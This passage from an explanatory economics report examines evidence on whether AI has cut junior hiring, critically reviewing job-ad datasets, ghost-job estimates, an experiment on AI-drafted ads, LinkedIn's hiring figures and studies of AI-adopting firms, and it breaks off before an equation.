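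Employers may have stopped advertising some junior jobs, or they may have stopped stating how much experience those jobs require. The researchers trained a program to estimate the level of ads that didn't state the experience required, using details such as the title, skills and salary. It was right about 74 percent of the time on ads whose level was known. The program estimated that the unlabelled ads had also shifted towards senior jobs after November 2022. This makes it less likely that the whole change was one of wording, but the program's error rate means that some of it could have been.

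The share of job ads that are for junior roles still seems to be falling, but not necessarily because of AI. Coresignal (2026), a company that sells data on jobs, compared US ads from January to May 2026 with those from the same months of 2025. Entry-level jobs made up a smaller share of all ads in 2026. Among the entry-level ads, the share for office jobs exposed to AI grew, while the share for manual and in-person jobs shrank. If AI were the main reason for the decline that year, the share for exposed jobs should have fallen.

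In software, the junior share of job ads can now fall even if the number of junior ads does not. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software ads had risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related jobs.

### Junior ads that ask for more

Employers have also asked for more experience in software ads. Among ads that stated a requirement, the average rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. Westby and colleagues found that practically the whole increase remained when they held the mix of job titles constant, which means employers wanted more experience for the same titles, such as "software engineer". A shift towards more senior titles added only about 0.01 years.

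This change probably explains part of the fall in junior ads. In October 2022 there were about 20 junior ads for every 50 senior ones. If employers raised the experience required in two of those 20 from three years to four, there would be 18 junior and 52 senior ads, and the ratio of junior to senior ads would fall by 13.5 percent. That is almost the entire effect the team measured, but no jobs would have been lost. A longer internship might then help graduates by giving them the missing year of experience, whereas it would not help if the jobs no longer existed.

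The evidence on skills is weaker. For each of the 100 skills that employers requested most, Westby and colleagues calculated what share of the ads requesting it were junior. They compared the share in November 2023 with a straight-line forecast based on the trend from October 2021 to October 2022. The junior share was 3.6 percentage points above the forecast for problem solving, 2 points above it for attention to detail, and almost 17 points below it for machine learning. The team concluded that employers now want juniors with skills that complement AI.

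But a 13-month trend is a poor guide to the following year. Interpersonal communication ranks first, at 21 points above its forecast, only because the trend implied that no ads requesting it would be junior. The results for problem solving and attention to detail are more plausible, but they are small enough to be noise in the forecasts.

Junior software ads declined even when they requested specialist AI skills. The number requesting at least one such skill fell 46 percent, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024. (Westby and colleagues give 86.1 percent, which is the drop divided by the later number.) Senior ads requesting these skills fell by only 9 percent. The skills counted are mostly methods and tools for building AI systems, so these figures do not show whether juniors benefit from knowing how to use a chatbot to write code. Revelio Labs found that, across all fields,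 ads mentioning the use of AI tools are more common above entry level, and that the gap has widened since late 2023.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined changes in the tasks listed in job ads. They sampled 9.4 million of the more than 188 million Lightcast ads published between January 2021 and June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each ad and judged whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time they take. Because each ad has its own exposure score, an occupation's score can change when employers rewrite its ads.

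The average exposure of an ad rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. The researchers split the decline into the part due to advertising different jobs and the part due to changing the tasks within similar jobs. Suppose half of all ads are for clerks, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for technicians, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.50. Later, only 40 percent of ads are for clerks, and their exposure has dropped to 0.7 because employers took some routine drafting out of the job. The average is now 0.40. The change in mix alone would have lowered the average by 0.06, and the change in clerks' tasks alone by 0.05. These add up to 0.11, but the average fell by only 0.10. The difference of 0.01 is called the interaction, and it arises because the redesigned job now accounts for fewer ads.

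From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs advertised accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure to AI, the redesign of jobs for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for the rest. Among senior ads, the mix accounted for 71 percent. Among junior ads, the mix, redesign and the interaction all contributed substantially. The work offered to junior staff may therefore have changed even where the number of junior ads has not fallen.

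But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and did not estimate how many junior ads employers had cut. The rise and fall in average exposure also resembles the boom and slump in technology hiring. Software jobs are highly exposed, so a drop in their share of all ads would lower the average, whatever caused the drop. This objection applies less to redesign, which they measured within the same occupation, industry and level of seniority.

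PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, makes the boldest claim about junior requirements, based on more than a billion ads from around the world in its 2026 AI Jobs Barometer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’*, reports that in the most exposed occupations, 52 percent of the skills newly appearing in entry-level ads were traditionally associated with experienced workers, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed occupations. These skills include leadership and strategic decision-making. Since 2019, openings for entry-level jobs that ask for such skills have grown 35 percent, while openings for traditional entry-level jobs have shrunk 10 percent.

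PwC's finding points in the same direction as the software results, but the 52 percent refers to new skills, not ads, so it does not mean that half of all entry-level jobs now require leadership. The comparison also begins three years before ChatGPT. Zakerinia and colleagues found that skill requirements fell in jobs that AI can automate and rose only in jobs where people work with it, so employers are not raising requirements in all exposed work. An employer can also easily add "leadership" to an ad and may still hire a graduate who has never led anyone.

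## How well do online advertisements measure hiring?

Online ads show fairly well which kinds of workers employers want, but they are a poor measure of how many workers employers hire. One reason is that the number of hires per ad changes over time. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) reports that the US had 0.75 hires per ad in 2018 and less than 0.5 in 2023. At those rates, 1,000 ads would have led to 750 hires in 2018 and fewer than 500 in 2023, a drop that a count of ads would not show.

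### From a vacancy to a row in a dataset

Suppose a bank has 20 places for graduate analysts. It gives six to last summer's interns, fills four at university recruitment events and two through staff recommendations, and moves one person over from a branch. It advertises none of these 13 places. For the other seven, the bank publishes a single ad on its website, and three job boards copy it. A data company collects all four versions and recognises three as the same job. One board has changed the title, so the company counts that version separately, and its dataset has two rows for the 20 new analysts.

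If the bank takes only ten graduates the following year, it will probably publish the same ad, and the dataset will have two rows again. A cut in graduate recruitment can therefore leave the number of ads unchanged. Employers more often advertise senior jobs one at a time, so a cut in senior hiring is more likely to reduce the number of ads.

Some employers post more ads than they have jobs to fill. *Why is it so hard to find a job now* (Ng, 2024) cites the owner of a US aircraft-parts company who needed one worker but paid a job site $400 a month for a package of three ads, so the two extra ads cost her nothing more.

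Ads can also outlast the vacancy. The Congressional Research Service's *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025) notes that an employer may take down the original ad without realising that other sites have copied it. Albrecht, Decreuse and Vroman call these outdated ads phantom vacancies in *Directed Search with Phantom Vacancies* (2023), and note that older ads are more likely to be phantoms. Phantoms therefore distort a count of active ads more than a count of newly posted ads.

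Data companies use different rules to remove duplicate ads. Lightcast merges matching ads within a 60-day period. Coresignal's *Companies Building AI Are Hiring More Junior Office Workers, Not Fewer* (2026) describes merging ads only if they have the same company, title, city and date. If an employer posted a new ad for the same job every week for eight weeks, Lightcast would count one ad and Coresignal apparently eight.

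Researchers then remove more ads themselves. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, drops ads for internships and part-time jobs, as well as ads from staffing firms. This is reasonable in a study of which firms adopt AI, but it would exclude several common routes into a first job from a study of junior workers.

A data company's coverage can also change much faster than the job market. Coresignal's sample of entry-level ads for January to May grew by 161 percent, from 346,532 in 2025 to 905,658 in 2026, because Coresignal was collecting more ads. It therefore reports shares instead of totals, but shares can also change if the new ads come from different employers. The AI-exposed share of entry-level ads rose by 3.2 percentage points across all employers but by only 1.5 points among employers that advertised in both years, so about half the rise came from changes in which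 employers were in the data. Better coverage may also explain part of the fall in the entry-level share of all ads, from 34.7 to 30.6 percent.

### Checks against official figures

Many later papers rely on Hershbein and Kahn's (2018) *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, which checked online job ads against official data. It used US ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, collected by Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast. The total number of ads followed official job openings reasonably well. Compared with official employment figures, the ads included too many skilled jobs, such as those in computing and management, and too few in fields such as construction and food service. But this imbalance stayed fairly stable, so it did little to distort a study of changes over time.

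That check ended seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and more recent figures are less reassuring. LinkUp's count of active US ads has changed little since early 2022. Over much of that period, official openings fell from a record high to the levels of 2018 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. LinkUp's total therefore did not show the end of the hiring boom. Wider coverage, ads that stay online longer or more ads per vacancy could each explain the difference.

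BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* shows a similar gap between ads and hires. BambooHR sells personnel software and can see both its clients' ads and their hires. It reports that the number of ads is stable while completed hires keep falling, and that applicants per ad rose from about 46 in 2021 to 95 in 2025. Its clients are not a representative sample of employers, but the comparison is still useful because the ads and hires come from the same firms.

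The government's monthly survey of employers breaks openings down by industry but not by occupation or seniority, so no official figure can confirm a fall in junior ads. A series of ads can match the official total even if its split between junior and senior jobs is wrong.

### Ghost jobs

There are no official statistics on how many ads are for ghost jobs, which the employer doesn't plan to fill soon, if at all. Most estimates come from companies that sell recruitment services.

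The best regular estimate comes from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company that can see what its clients do after they publish an ad. It counts an ad as a ghost job if at least one person applied but the employer took no further step, such as holding an interview or setting a test. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (2026) reports that 19 percent of ads were ghost jobs by this measure in the second quarter of 2026. The share has changed little. Fortune (2025) gave a range of 18 to 22 percent, and SHRM, a US association for human-resources staff, reported in 2024 that it had been about 20 percent in every quarter since 2022.

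Greenhouse's measure has the advantage of recording what employers did, not what they said in a survey. But it would count an ad as a ghost job even if the employer intended to hire when it published the ad, then froze the budget or promoted someone from within. It would also miss an employer that interviewed people with no intention of hiring anyone.

Ng used a different method and concluded that up to 21 percent of ads may be ghost jobs. He collected 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews from Glassdoor, a site where people rate employers. ChatGPT labelled some of the reviews according to whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng used these labels to train a smaller model that classified the rest. One of his examples describes a three-month process in which nobody asked about the applicant's abilities or brought up pay. This could be either a ghost job or a badly run search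 for a real employee, and Ng had no way to check.

The methods behind the 19 and 21 percent figures count almost entirely different ads, so the figures do not confirm each other. Greenhouse counts ads for which nobody got an interview, while nearly all of Ng's reviewers had been interviewed. If both figures were right, the true share of ghost jobs would be well above 20 percent.

Some other estimates are much weaker:

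- Escalera (2025), in *The Ghost Job Economy*, arrives at one in three by subtracting a month's hires from the number of official openings. But openings are a stock and hires are a flow. If an employer always has 100 vacancies open and takes six weeks to fill each one, it makes about 67 hires a month. Escalera's method would count the other 33 as ghost jobs, although the employer fills every vacancy.
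- Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* flags any ad on Indeed that has been online for 30 days or more. This measures an ad's age, and a job that is hard to fill can easily stay open for a month.
- Entrepreneur reports an estimate by ResumeUp.AI, a careers website, that 27.4 percent of US ads on LinkedIn are probably ghost jobs. An outsider can see how long an ad has been online, but not whether the employer intends to hire.

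Researchers also disagree about whether ghost jobs inflate the official count of openings. Ng thinks they do, because nobody verifies an employer's statement that it is actively recruiting and that the job could start within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service thinks this is unlikely if employers answer honestly. An employer might advertise a fictitious job to look successful or to collect applications, but reporting that job in a confidential government survey would achieve neither. This argument seems stronger, though it is unclear whether an employer that keeps an ad online all year just in case is "actively recruiting". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics whether it has studied the problem.

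For research on trends, changes in the share of ghost jobs matter more than its level. If one ad in five is always a ghost job, the total is too high every year, but its percentage change is correct. Greenhouse's figures suggest that this has been roughly true for its clients as a whole since 2022, but not in every industry. *'Ghost jobs' are rising in this bellwether for the white-collar economy* (Boyle, 2024) reports that the share in consulting, which recruits many graduates, rose from 26 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 31 percent in the second quarter of 2024. If consulting firms had published 1,000 ads in each of those quarters, real openings would have fallen from 740 to 690, or about 7 percent.

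### When AI writes the ad

An employer might publish more ads simply because AI makes them easier to write. Wiles and Horton tested this in a randomised experiment on a large online marketplace where employers hire remote workers such as programmers, designers and copy editors (*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), gives detailed results.

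The experiment covered 181,962 employers who began writing their first ad on the site between 7 June and 20 July 2023. The site randomly offered some of them help from AI. Those who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and an OpenAI model wrote a full draft that they could edit. About three-quarters accepted, and most of them published the draft nearly unchanged. The others wrote their ads in the usual way. For every 1,000 employers in each group, the results were:

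| | AI not offered | AI offered |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published an ad | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Employers who hired someone | 48 | 48 |
| Share of ads that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |

Offering employers AI to help write job ads raised the number of ads by more than a fifth but did not increase the number of employers who hired. Average writing time fell from about 8 minutes to 4.5. The 2025 version of the paper gives slightly different estimates. Employers offered AI were 19 percent more likely to publish an ad and spent 44 percent less time writing it, but the number of hires again did not rise. Wiles and Horton estimate that the time job seekers wasted on each ad cost six times as much as the employer saved.

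They give two reasons why fewer ads led to a hire. AI encouraged people with little intention of hiring to publish an ad, and it made ads more generic, so the applicants were a poorer match. The first reason could account for the whole drop. If the 56 extra ads had led to no hires and the other 248 had done as well as before, 48 of the 304 ads would have led to a hire, or 15.8 percent, almost exactly the observed figure. But some of the extra ads may have led to hires, while generic wording made other ads fail. The ads in the AI group were indeed more alike, and their employers interviewed fewer applicants, about 1.35 per ad compared with 1.6 in the other group.

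The effect on established companies is probably smaller. Compared with 92 percent of employers who have advertised on the site before, only a quarter of first-time employers normally finish and publish their ad, so they had far more to gain from help with writing. The experiment also counted only hires made within 14 days, and many companies take longer than that to hire a permanent employee.

AI drafting can also distort research into what employers require. In the experiment, ads for software jobs listed about 4.8 skills on average in the AI group and 4.5 in the other group, while ads for administrative jobs listed fewer skills than before. Employers were assigned at random, so these differences came from the writing tool, not from changes in the work. A researcher who compared software ads from before and after ChatGPT could wrongly conclude that employers had raised their requirements.

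AI-drafted ads may also leave out required experience. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* compares two ads. One asks for a programmer with at least four years' experience and knowledge of two named languages. The other, drafted by AI, asks for an experienced go-getter with a software background. Researchers who classify ads by years of experience could label the first as senior, but would have to guess the second ad's level or leave it out. AI drafting could be one reason more software ads stated no experience requirement in the year after ChatGPT's release.

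*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* estimates that AI had modified 3 to 4 percent of LinkedIn job ads. The estimate is based on how often certain words appear across a large body of text, because tools that judge individual documents are unreliable. When the researchers tested this method on press releases with a known share of AI text, its error was as high as 3.3 percentage points. An error of that size in job ads would be about as large as the estimate. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, found a higher share at small firms, just below 10 percent. That is still far below the three-quarters of employers who accepted a draft in the experiment, perhaps because companies often reuse old ads and had no button to generate a new one.

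If employers commonly used AI to draft job ads, the number of ads could hide a fall in hiring. Suppose employers publish 1,000 ads one year and make 500 hires. The next year they make only 400 hires, which at the old rate would have meant 800 ads. But ads are now so easy to write that employers publish 25 percent more of them per hire. The total is again 1,000, even though hiring has fallen by a fifth.

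BambooHR's stable ads and falling hires fit this pattern, but they do not show that AI writing is the cause. In Revelio Labs' data, hires per ad had already fallen by a third by 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so other causes probably mattered more at first.

### Junior jobs under new titles

The opposite error occurs when junior jobs seem to disappear because employers have changed their titles, for example by no longer calling them junior. In Coresignal's data, the share of entry-level customer-service ads that were for in-person and call-centre jobs fell by 13.2 percentage points in a year. The jobs had moved to generic customer-service titles, which Coresignal leaves out of the in-person and call-centre category.

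Suppose employers in a city publish 1,000 ads, 300 with titles such as "junior analyst" and 700 for experienced staff. The next year they change 60 of the junior titles to "analyst" but hire just as many beginners, for the same work at the same pay. A researcher who relies on titles now counts 240 junior ads, a fall of 20 percent. If the researcher counts the 60 renamed ads as senior, the senior count rises to 760, and the ratio of junior to senior ads falls by 26 percent.

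If employers rename junior jobs without changing the work, the ads should still list the same tasks and salary as before, so a program that reads the whole ad can put many of them back in the junior group. Following the same employers to see whom they hired helps even more, but that requires profiles or payroll data.

### Which errors cancel out

Comparing junior with senior ads removes some of these errors. Let *J* and *S* be the real numbers of junior and senior vacancies, and let *a* and *b* be the number of ads that the dataset records for each junior and each senior vacancy. The recorded ratio is then

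(*J* × *a*) / (*S* × *b*) = (*J* / *S*) × (*a* / *b*).

The percentage change in this ratio is correct as long as *a*/*b* stays the same, even if the errors differ for juniors and seniors. For example, if the dataset always records half of junior vacancies and nearly all senior ones, the ratio is too low every year, but it still rises and falls by the right percentage.

Many errors therefore have little effect on the comparison. If a job board copies every ad twice instead of once, *a* and *b* rise together. They also rise together if a data company adds sites with the usual mix of junior and senior jobs, or if AI drafting leads employers to publish 20 percent more ads at both levels. Any of these changes would badly distort a simple count of junior ads over time.

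Comparing trends in junior and senior ads can mislead when an error grows for one group but not the other. Generic titles and missing experience requirements are the most serious examples, because they affect whether an ad is classified as junior or senior. Both can make junior hiring seem to fall when it hasn't, although a missing requirement can also remove a senior ad from the count. A move from public ads to internships and campus recruitment would also make junior hiring seem to fall, because there would be fewer ads per junior hire. If a company recruits fewer graduates through the same single ad, however, the number of ads stays the same and hides the cut.

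Ghost jobs could bias the comparison between junior and senior ads in either direction. If 20 percent of ads at both levels were ghost jobs, and the share then rose to 30 percent among senior ads only, there would be about 143 ads for every 100 real senior vacancies instead of 125. The ratio of junior to senior ads would fall by 12.5 percent even if no employer changed its hiring, which is almost as large as the 14 to 15 percent fall that Westby and colleagues found in software. There seems to be no good evidence on whether ghost jobs have increased more among senior ads, but a rise of 10 percentage points in a year would be unusual, since Greenhouse's overall figure has stayed close to 20 percent since 2022.

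## What do LinkedIn's own hiring figures show?

LinkedIn's figures show that employers have cut entry-level hiring about as much as other hiring since 2022. The company mostly blames the economy rather than AI. But some of its more detailed figures, especially those for software engineers, show beginners faring worse than experienced workers.

### How LinkedIn calculates its hiring rate

LinkedIn's hiring rate is based on people who report starting a job, not on job ads. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) defines the rate as the number of members who added a new employer to their profile in the month the job began, divided by the total number of members in the country. LinkedIn usually averages the rate over three months.

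LinkedIn's hiring rate counts a new job only if the member adds it to their profile by the end of the month in which it starts. Suppose a country has a million members, and 30,000 of them join a new employer in March. If 12,000 add the job by the end of the month, the hiring rate is 1.2 percent, and it doesn't change when the other 18,000 update their profiles later. This rule lets LinkedIn compare the latest month with earlier ones straight away, whereas Revelio Labs has to estimate the moves that people haven't entered yet. But the rate also depends on how promptly people update their profiles. If 30,000 members start jobs the following March and only 10,800 add them in time, the rate falls by 10 percent although hiring hasn't changed. New members who rarely change jobs also lower the rate, because they add to the number of members but seldom to the number of hires.

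Germany's statistical office, Destatis, tested the rate against social-insurance records. Its paper *LinkedIn Hiring Rate* reports a correlation of 0.84 between the monthly changes in the two series, where 1 would be a perfect match. Seasonal patterns in both series probably explain some of this agreement. The match was best in the information and communication sector, and poor in construction, mining and education.

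The long-term trend was less reliable. LinkedIn's rate rose much faster than the official figures up to 2021, possibly because its users change jobs more often than the average worker. LinkedIn's comparisons with 2019 are therefore less trustworthy than its year-on-year comparisons. Destatis compared industries but not levels of seniority, so its test doesn't show how well the rate measures entry-level hiring.

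### The warning about the bottom rung

In May 2025 Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, wrote in the New York Times that the bottom rung of the career ladder was breaking under pressure from AI. The long extracts in *Under pressure from AI, the bottom rung of the career ladder is breaking* (2025) cite figures on unemployment, career confidence and executives' opinions, but not LinkedIn's hiring data. The unemployment rate for US college graduates had risen 30 percent since September 2022, compared with about 18 percent for all workers. LinkedIn's index of career confidence, which covers nearly 500,000 professionals, was hitting new lows, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic age group. In a LinkedIn survey of over 3,000 executives, 63 percent agreed that AI would eventually take on some of the mundane tasks they give to entry-level employees.

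Only the unemployment figure concerns actual jobs, and it is less striking than it looks. If the rate started at 2 percent for graduates and 3.5 percent for all workers, a 30 percent rise for graduates would take theirs to 2.6 percent and an 18 percent rise for all workers would take theirs to about 4.1 percent, an increase of about 0.6 percentage points in each case. The figure also appears to cover graduates of all ages. The survey asked executives for a prediction about tasks, and an executive could easily agree with that prediction and still plan to hire more graduates.

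Raman blamed economic uncertainty as well as AI, describing a "perfect storm" of the two in Yang and Edic's June 2025 interview, *How AI may be robbing new college graduates of traditional entry-level jobs*. In *AI is ‘breaking’ entry-level jobs that Gen Z workers need to launch careers*, Ma (2025) noted that there was no definitive evidence that AI had caused the weak job market.

Raman's colleague Daniel Shapero, then LinkedIn's chief operating officer, wasn't ready to say that the bottom rung of the career ladder was broken (Marioni, 2025, *LinkedIn COO says the bottom rung of Gen Z's job ladder isn't breaking*). He expected entry-level work to change instead. As a young consultant at Bain, he spent much of his time making slides and looking for research reports in the library. Software now does that work, he said, but Bain still hires many graduates.

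### LinkedIn's figures for the United States

The hiring figures LinkedIn published in January 2026 gave little support to Raman's warning. US hiring in October 2025 was 23 percent below its level six years earlier, but entry-level hiring followed the same pattern as experienced hiring. The company concluded that "we do not see AI impacting entry-level roles—yet".

LinkedIn attributes most of the change in US hiring over the previous three years to interest rates, citing a chart in which the hiring rate falls as inflation-adjusted interest rates rise. That explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT appeared during the same period, and the chart can't separate the two possible causes. LinkedIn's figures by firm size don't fit the explanation well. LinkedIn notes that small businesses are more exposed to higher interest rates, yet between July 2019 and July 2025 US hiring fell by 21 percent at small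 firms and 39 percent at those with over 10,000 employees. Large firms also adopt AI more often, though they differ from small ones in many other ways.

LinkedIn also compared 18 types of work and found that hiring had not slowed more in those most exposed to AI than in the rest. Between October 2019 and October 2025, hiring fell by 5 percent in administrative work, 13 percent in customer support and 32 percent in marketing, all of which LinkedIn considers highly exposed. From 2022 to 2025, the entry-level share rose by 1.1 percentage points in customer support, where chatbots can do much of the work, and fell by 1.4 points in accounting and 1.5 points in media and communication. LinkedIn doesn't give the starting shares, so it is hard to judge the size of these changes. A fall of 1.5 points would be much more significant from 10 percent than from 40 percent.

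The figures for software engineers are less reassuring than LinkedIn's description of them. LinkedIn reports that entry-level and experienced engineers "now face similar hiring conditions". But entry-level hiring had grown faster since the late 2010s, so it must have fallen further to reach a similar level. For example, if entry-level hiring had risen to 1.6 times its 2016 level and experienced hiring to 1.3 times, and both then dropped to 0.8 times, entry-level hiring would have fallen by 50 percent and experienced hiring by 38 percent. A larger fall in entry-level hiring fits both the relative decline in junior software ads that Westby and colleagues found and LinkedIn's own explanation that an unusual boom in entry-level hiring ended.

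Competition for these jobs has probably increased too. LinkedIn reports a record number of computer science graduates, although its figures for 2023 to 2025 are projections from earlier years. The hiring rate doesn't measure how many graduates compete for each job. If the number of graduates doubled and hiring stayed the same, the rate would barely move, but each graduate's chances would roughly halve.

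LinkedIn's claim that AI adoption is slow is weak evidence that AI has had little effect. LinkedIn says only 3 percent of its US members are skilled in AI, but it counts only people who list at least two AI engineering skills or work in AI engineering. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day wouldn't qualify. The household survey that SIEPR cites gives a far higher figure for AI use at work.

The decline in US hiring has continued. In a guide for graduates, LinkedIn (2026) reported that entry-level hiring between December 2025 and February 2026 was 6 percent lower than a year earlier, while hiring for middle management was 10 percent lower. The smaller fall may still have hurt beginners at least as much, because a manager who can't find a new job usually keeps the old one, while a graduate may have no job. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* gives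 an unemployment rate of 6.4 percent for people aged 20 to 24 in March 2026, compared with 4.3 percent overall, though young people normally have the higher rate.

### The UK snapshot

*A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), by LinkedIn and the British government's AI & the Future of Work Unit, provides the most detailed public figures on entry-level hiring. It draws on data from over 40 million UK members. Hiring in April 2026 was 14 percent lower than a year earlier, and it had fallen in every industry LinkedIn tracks. Averaged across industries, entry-level hiring fell at about the same rate as other hiring.

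Such an average can hide an effect in a few occupations. Suppose employers made 1,000 entry-level hires last year, 100 of them in occupations where AI can do much of the work. A weak economy alone would cut hiring by 12 percent everywhere, to 880. If AI deepens the fall in the exposed occupations to 28 percent, employers hire 72 people in them instead of 88, and the total is 864. AI has then cut hiring in those occupations by almost a fifth from what it would otherwise have been, but the overall fall has only grown from 12 to 13.6 percent.

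The snapshot does show large differences between occupations. Of the 38 entry-level occupations with enough hires to track, 30 declined and 8 grew:

| | Change in UK hiring, year to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accountant | −29% |
| Graphic designer | −28% |
| Software engineer | −27% |
| Product manager | −24% |
| Data analyst | −15% |
| Legal assistant | −14% |
| *All hiring, at every level* | *−14%* |
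| Data engineer | −11% |
| Business development representative | +16% |
| Sales development representative | +17% |
| Retail assistant | +25% |

The snapshot notes that AI has become visibly more capable in most of the declining occupations, and calls this consistent with an effect of AI but not proof of one. The pattern is weaker than it first appears. Hiring for data analysts and legal assistants, which the snapshot lists among the steepest declines, fell about as much as hiring in general, and hiring for data engineers fell less. Employers hired more sales development representatives, who contact potential customers and also do a lot of writing that a chatbot could help with. The snapshot starts with the occupations that declined and looks for what they have in common, instead of ranking occupations by an exposure score, which makes it easy to find a pattern that is partly chance.

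If AI is replacing beginners in particular, junior hiring in these occupations should have fallen more than senior hiring. The snapshot contradicts itself about whether it did. Its key messages say that hiring for these roles fell at all levels of seniority. Its conclusion says that the same occupations aren't among the weakest when all levels are combined, and that the weakness is "specific to the junior tier". Both could be roughly true if hiring fell at every level but much further for juniors. Senior hiring figures for each occupation would settle this, but the snapshot doesn't give them.

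LinkedIn also compares hiring by level within four broad areas of work, and only engineering clearly fits the idea that AI is replacing juniors. Entry-level engineering hiring fell by 19 percent and senior hiring by 10 percent, a gap that appeared only in early 2026. In finance, hiring fell by about the same amount at each level. Senior hiring fell more than entry-level hiring in both law (20 percent compared with 12 percent) and sales (15 percent compared with 6 percent). The average therefore hides large differences between occupations, but these figures don't establish that AI caused them.

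The snapshot offers two other explanations. Since 2022, employers in technology, finance and professional services have had many more applicants than employers in fields such as construction and retail, so they can wait for someone with experience. Applicants may also have the wrong skills. For both data analysts and legal assistants, none of the ten skills in shortest supply is among the ten in greatest surplus.

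Part of this mismatch comes from how skills are labelled. For data analysts, the shortage list includes "Visualization" and "Data Models", while the surplus list includes "Data Visualization" and "Data Modeling". The lists also cover workers at all levels, so they don't show that beginners in particular lack these skills.

### Other regions and a "frozen" market

LinkedIn reached a similar conclusion for the European Union, where it found no evidence of a broad fall in hiring caused by AI. PPC Land's *LinkedIn data shows EU hiring at 26% below 2019* reports that EU hiring in January 2026 was 15 percent lower than a year earlier and that entry-level hiring followed the overall rate. Jobs more exposed to AI weren't declining faster than others. However, LinkedIn estimated that about 12 percent of workers in the EU and UK are highly exposed to AI and have skills that don't transfer easily to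 other jobs.

Overall hiring in India is well above its pre-pandemic level. People Matters, a human-resources news site, reports that entry-level hiring at Indian firms with up to ten employees rose 168 percent between 2023 and 2025. LinkedIn's data for India are less complete than its data for many other countries. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note from the OECD, normally requires LinkedIn to cover at least 40 percent of a country's workforce but makes an exception for India.

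In January 2026, Shapero argued in an article for the World Economic Forum that the labour market hadn't retreated as many headlines suggested. By November he was LinkedIn's chief executive and called it "a frozen job market" that was tougher for people early in their careers. Royle (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO warns the job market is ‘frozen’*, also reports his view that young applicants have an advantage because employers believe they know how to use AI.

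When few people leave their jobs, few vacancies open up, which can keep beginners out of work even without AI. People who already have jobs can wait for conditions to improve. LinkedIn's January figures showed job changes at a ten-year low, while US layoffs were only moving back towards their historical average. But AI could also be part of the reason so few people are changing jobs, if firms leave positions unfilled because they expect to need fewer people soon.

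### How much outsiders can check

LinkedIn sells recruitment tools, advertising and online courses, and its owner, Microsoft, sells AI products. The January report promotes LinkedIn's courses and AI hiring tools alongside the statistics. The company has an interest in telling employers to keep hiring and workers to learn about AI. This interest could bias its figures in either direction, since Raman's warning could sell courses just as well as Shapero's optimism.

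LinkedIn counts 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. About 774,000 of these are for data annotators, who label the examples used to train AI systems. LinkedIn also states that AI is creating more jobs than it is replacing, but its figures do not show this because they include no estimate of how many jobs AI has replaced.

Outsiders can compare the overall hiring rate with official records, as Destatis did, but they can do little to check the entry-level figures. Neither the January report nor the UK snapshot explains how LinkedIn decides that a job is entry-level, and both give percentage changes without the number of hires. The 29 percent fall for accountants could be from 1,000 hires to 710 or from 100 to 71, and chance could explain much more of the fall if the numbers were the smaller ones. LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit recommend using the data to supplement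 administrative records, and a new AI Economics Institute will combine the data with other sources. Independent researchers have mostly used profiles collected by firms such as Revelio Labs instead, which let them follow hiring at individual companies.

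## Do firms that adopt AI employ fewer juniors, according to LinkedIn profiles?

Firms that adopt AI probably employ fewer juniors, at least in programming, but the answer depends on how researchers identify adopters and which firms they compare them with. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that over six quarters, junior employment at US firms adopting generative AI fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) used the same profile data but found that the firms spending most on AI per employee took on more juniors.

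### Finding the adopters

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger follow about 65 million workers at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025. The profiles and job ads both come from Revelio Labs, and "junior" again means Revelio's two lowest seniority levels. They downloaded the profiles again in April 2026, which gave people at least a year to record a new job.

To find adopters, they searched 198.8 million ads for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "prompt engineering", and found 603,152 matches, many of which mentioned AI only in passing. A language model read the matches and picked out 131,845 that sought someone to install or run generative AI in the firm's work. They counted the 10,433 firms that placed these ads as adopters.

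The profiles give some support to this method. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions that mention generative AI terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

Adopters are only 3.7 percent of the firms but hold 16 percent of the positions, and they are unusual in other ways:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
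| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |

### Three comparisons

Hosseini and Lichtinger first compared junior employment at adopters and at all other firms. It followed the same path in both groups from 2015 until the end of 2022. Junior employment at adopters then began to fall, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

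They then compared juniors with seniors in the same firm. Leaving out terms that the other controls absorb, their equation is

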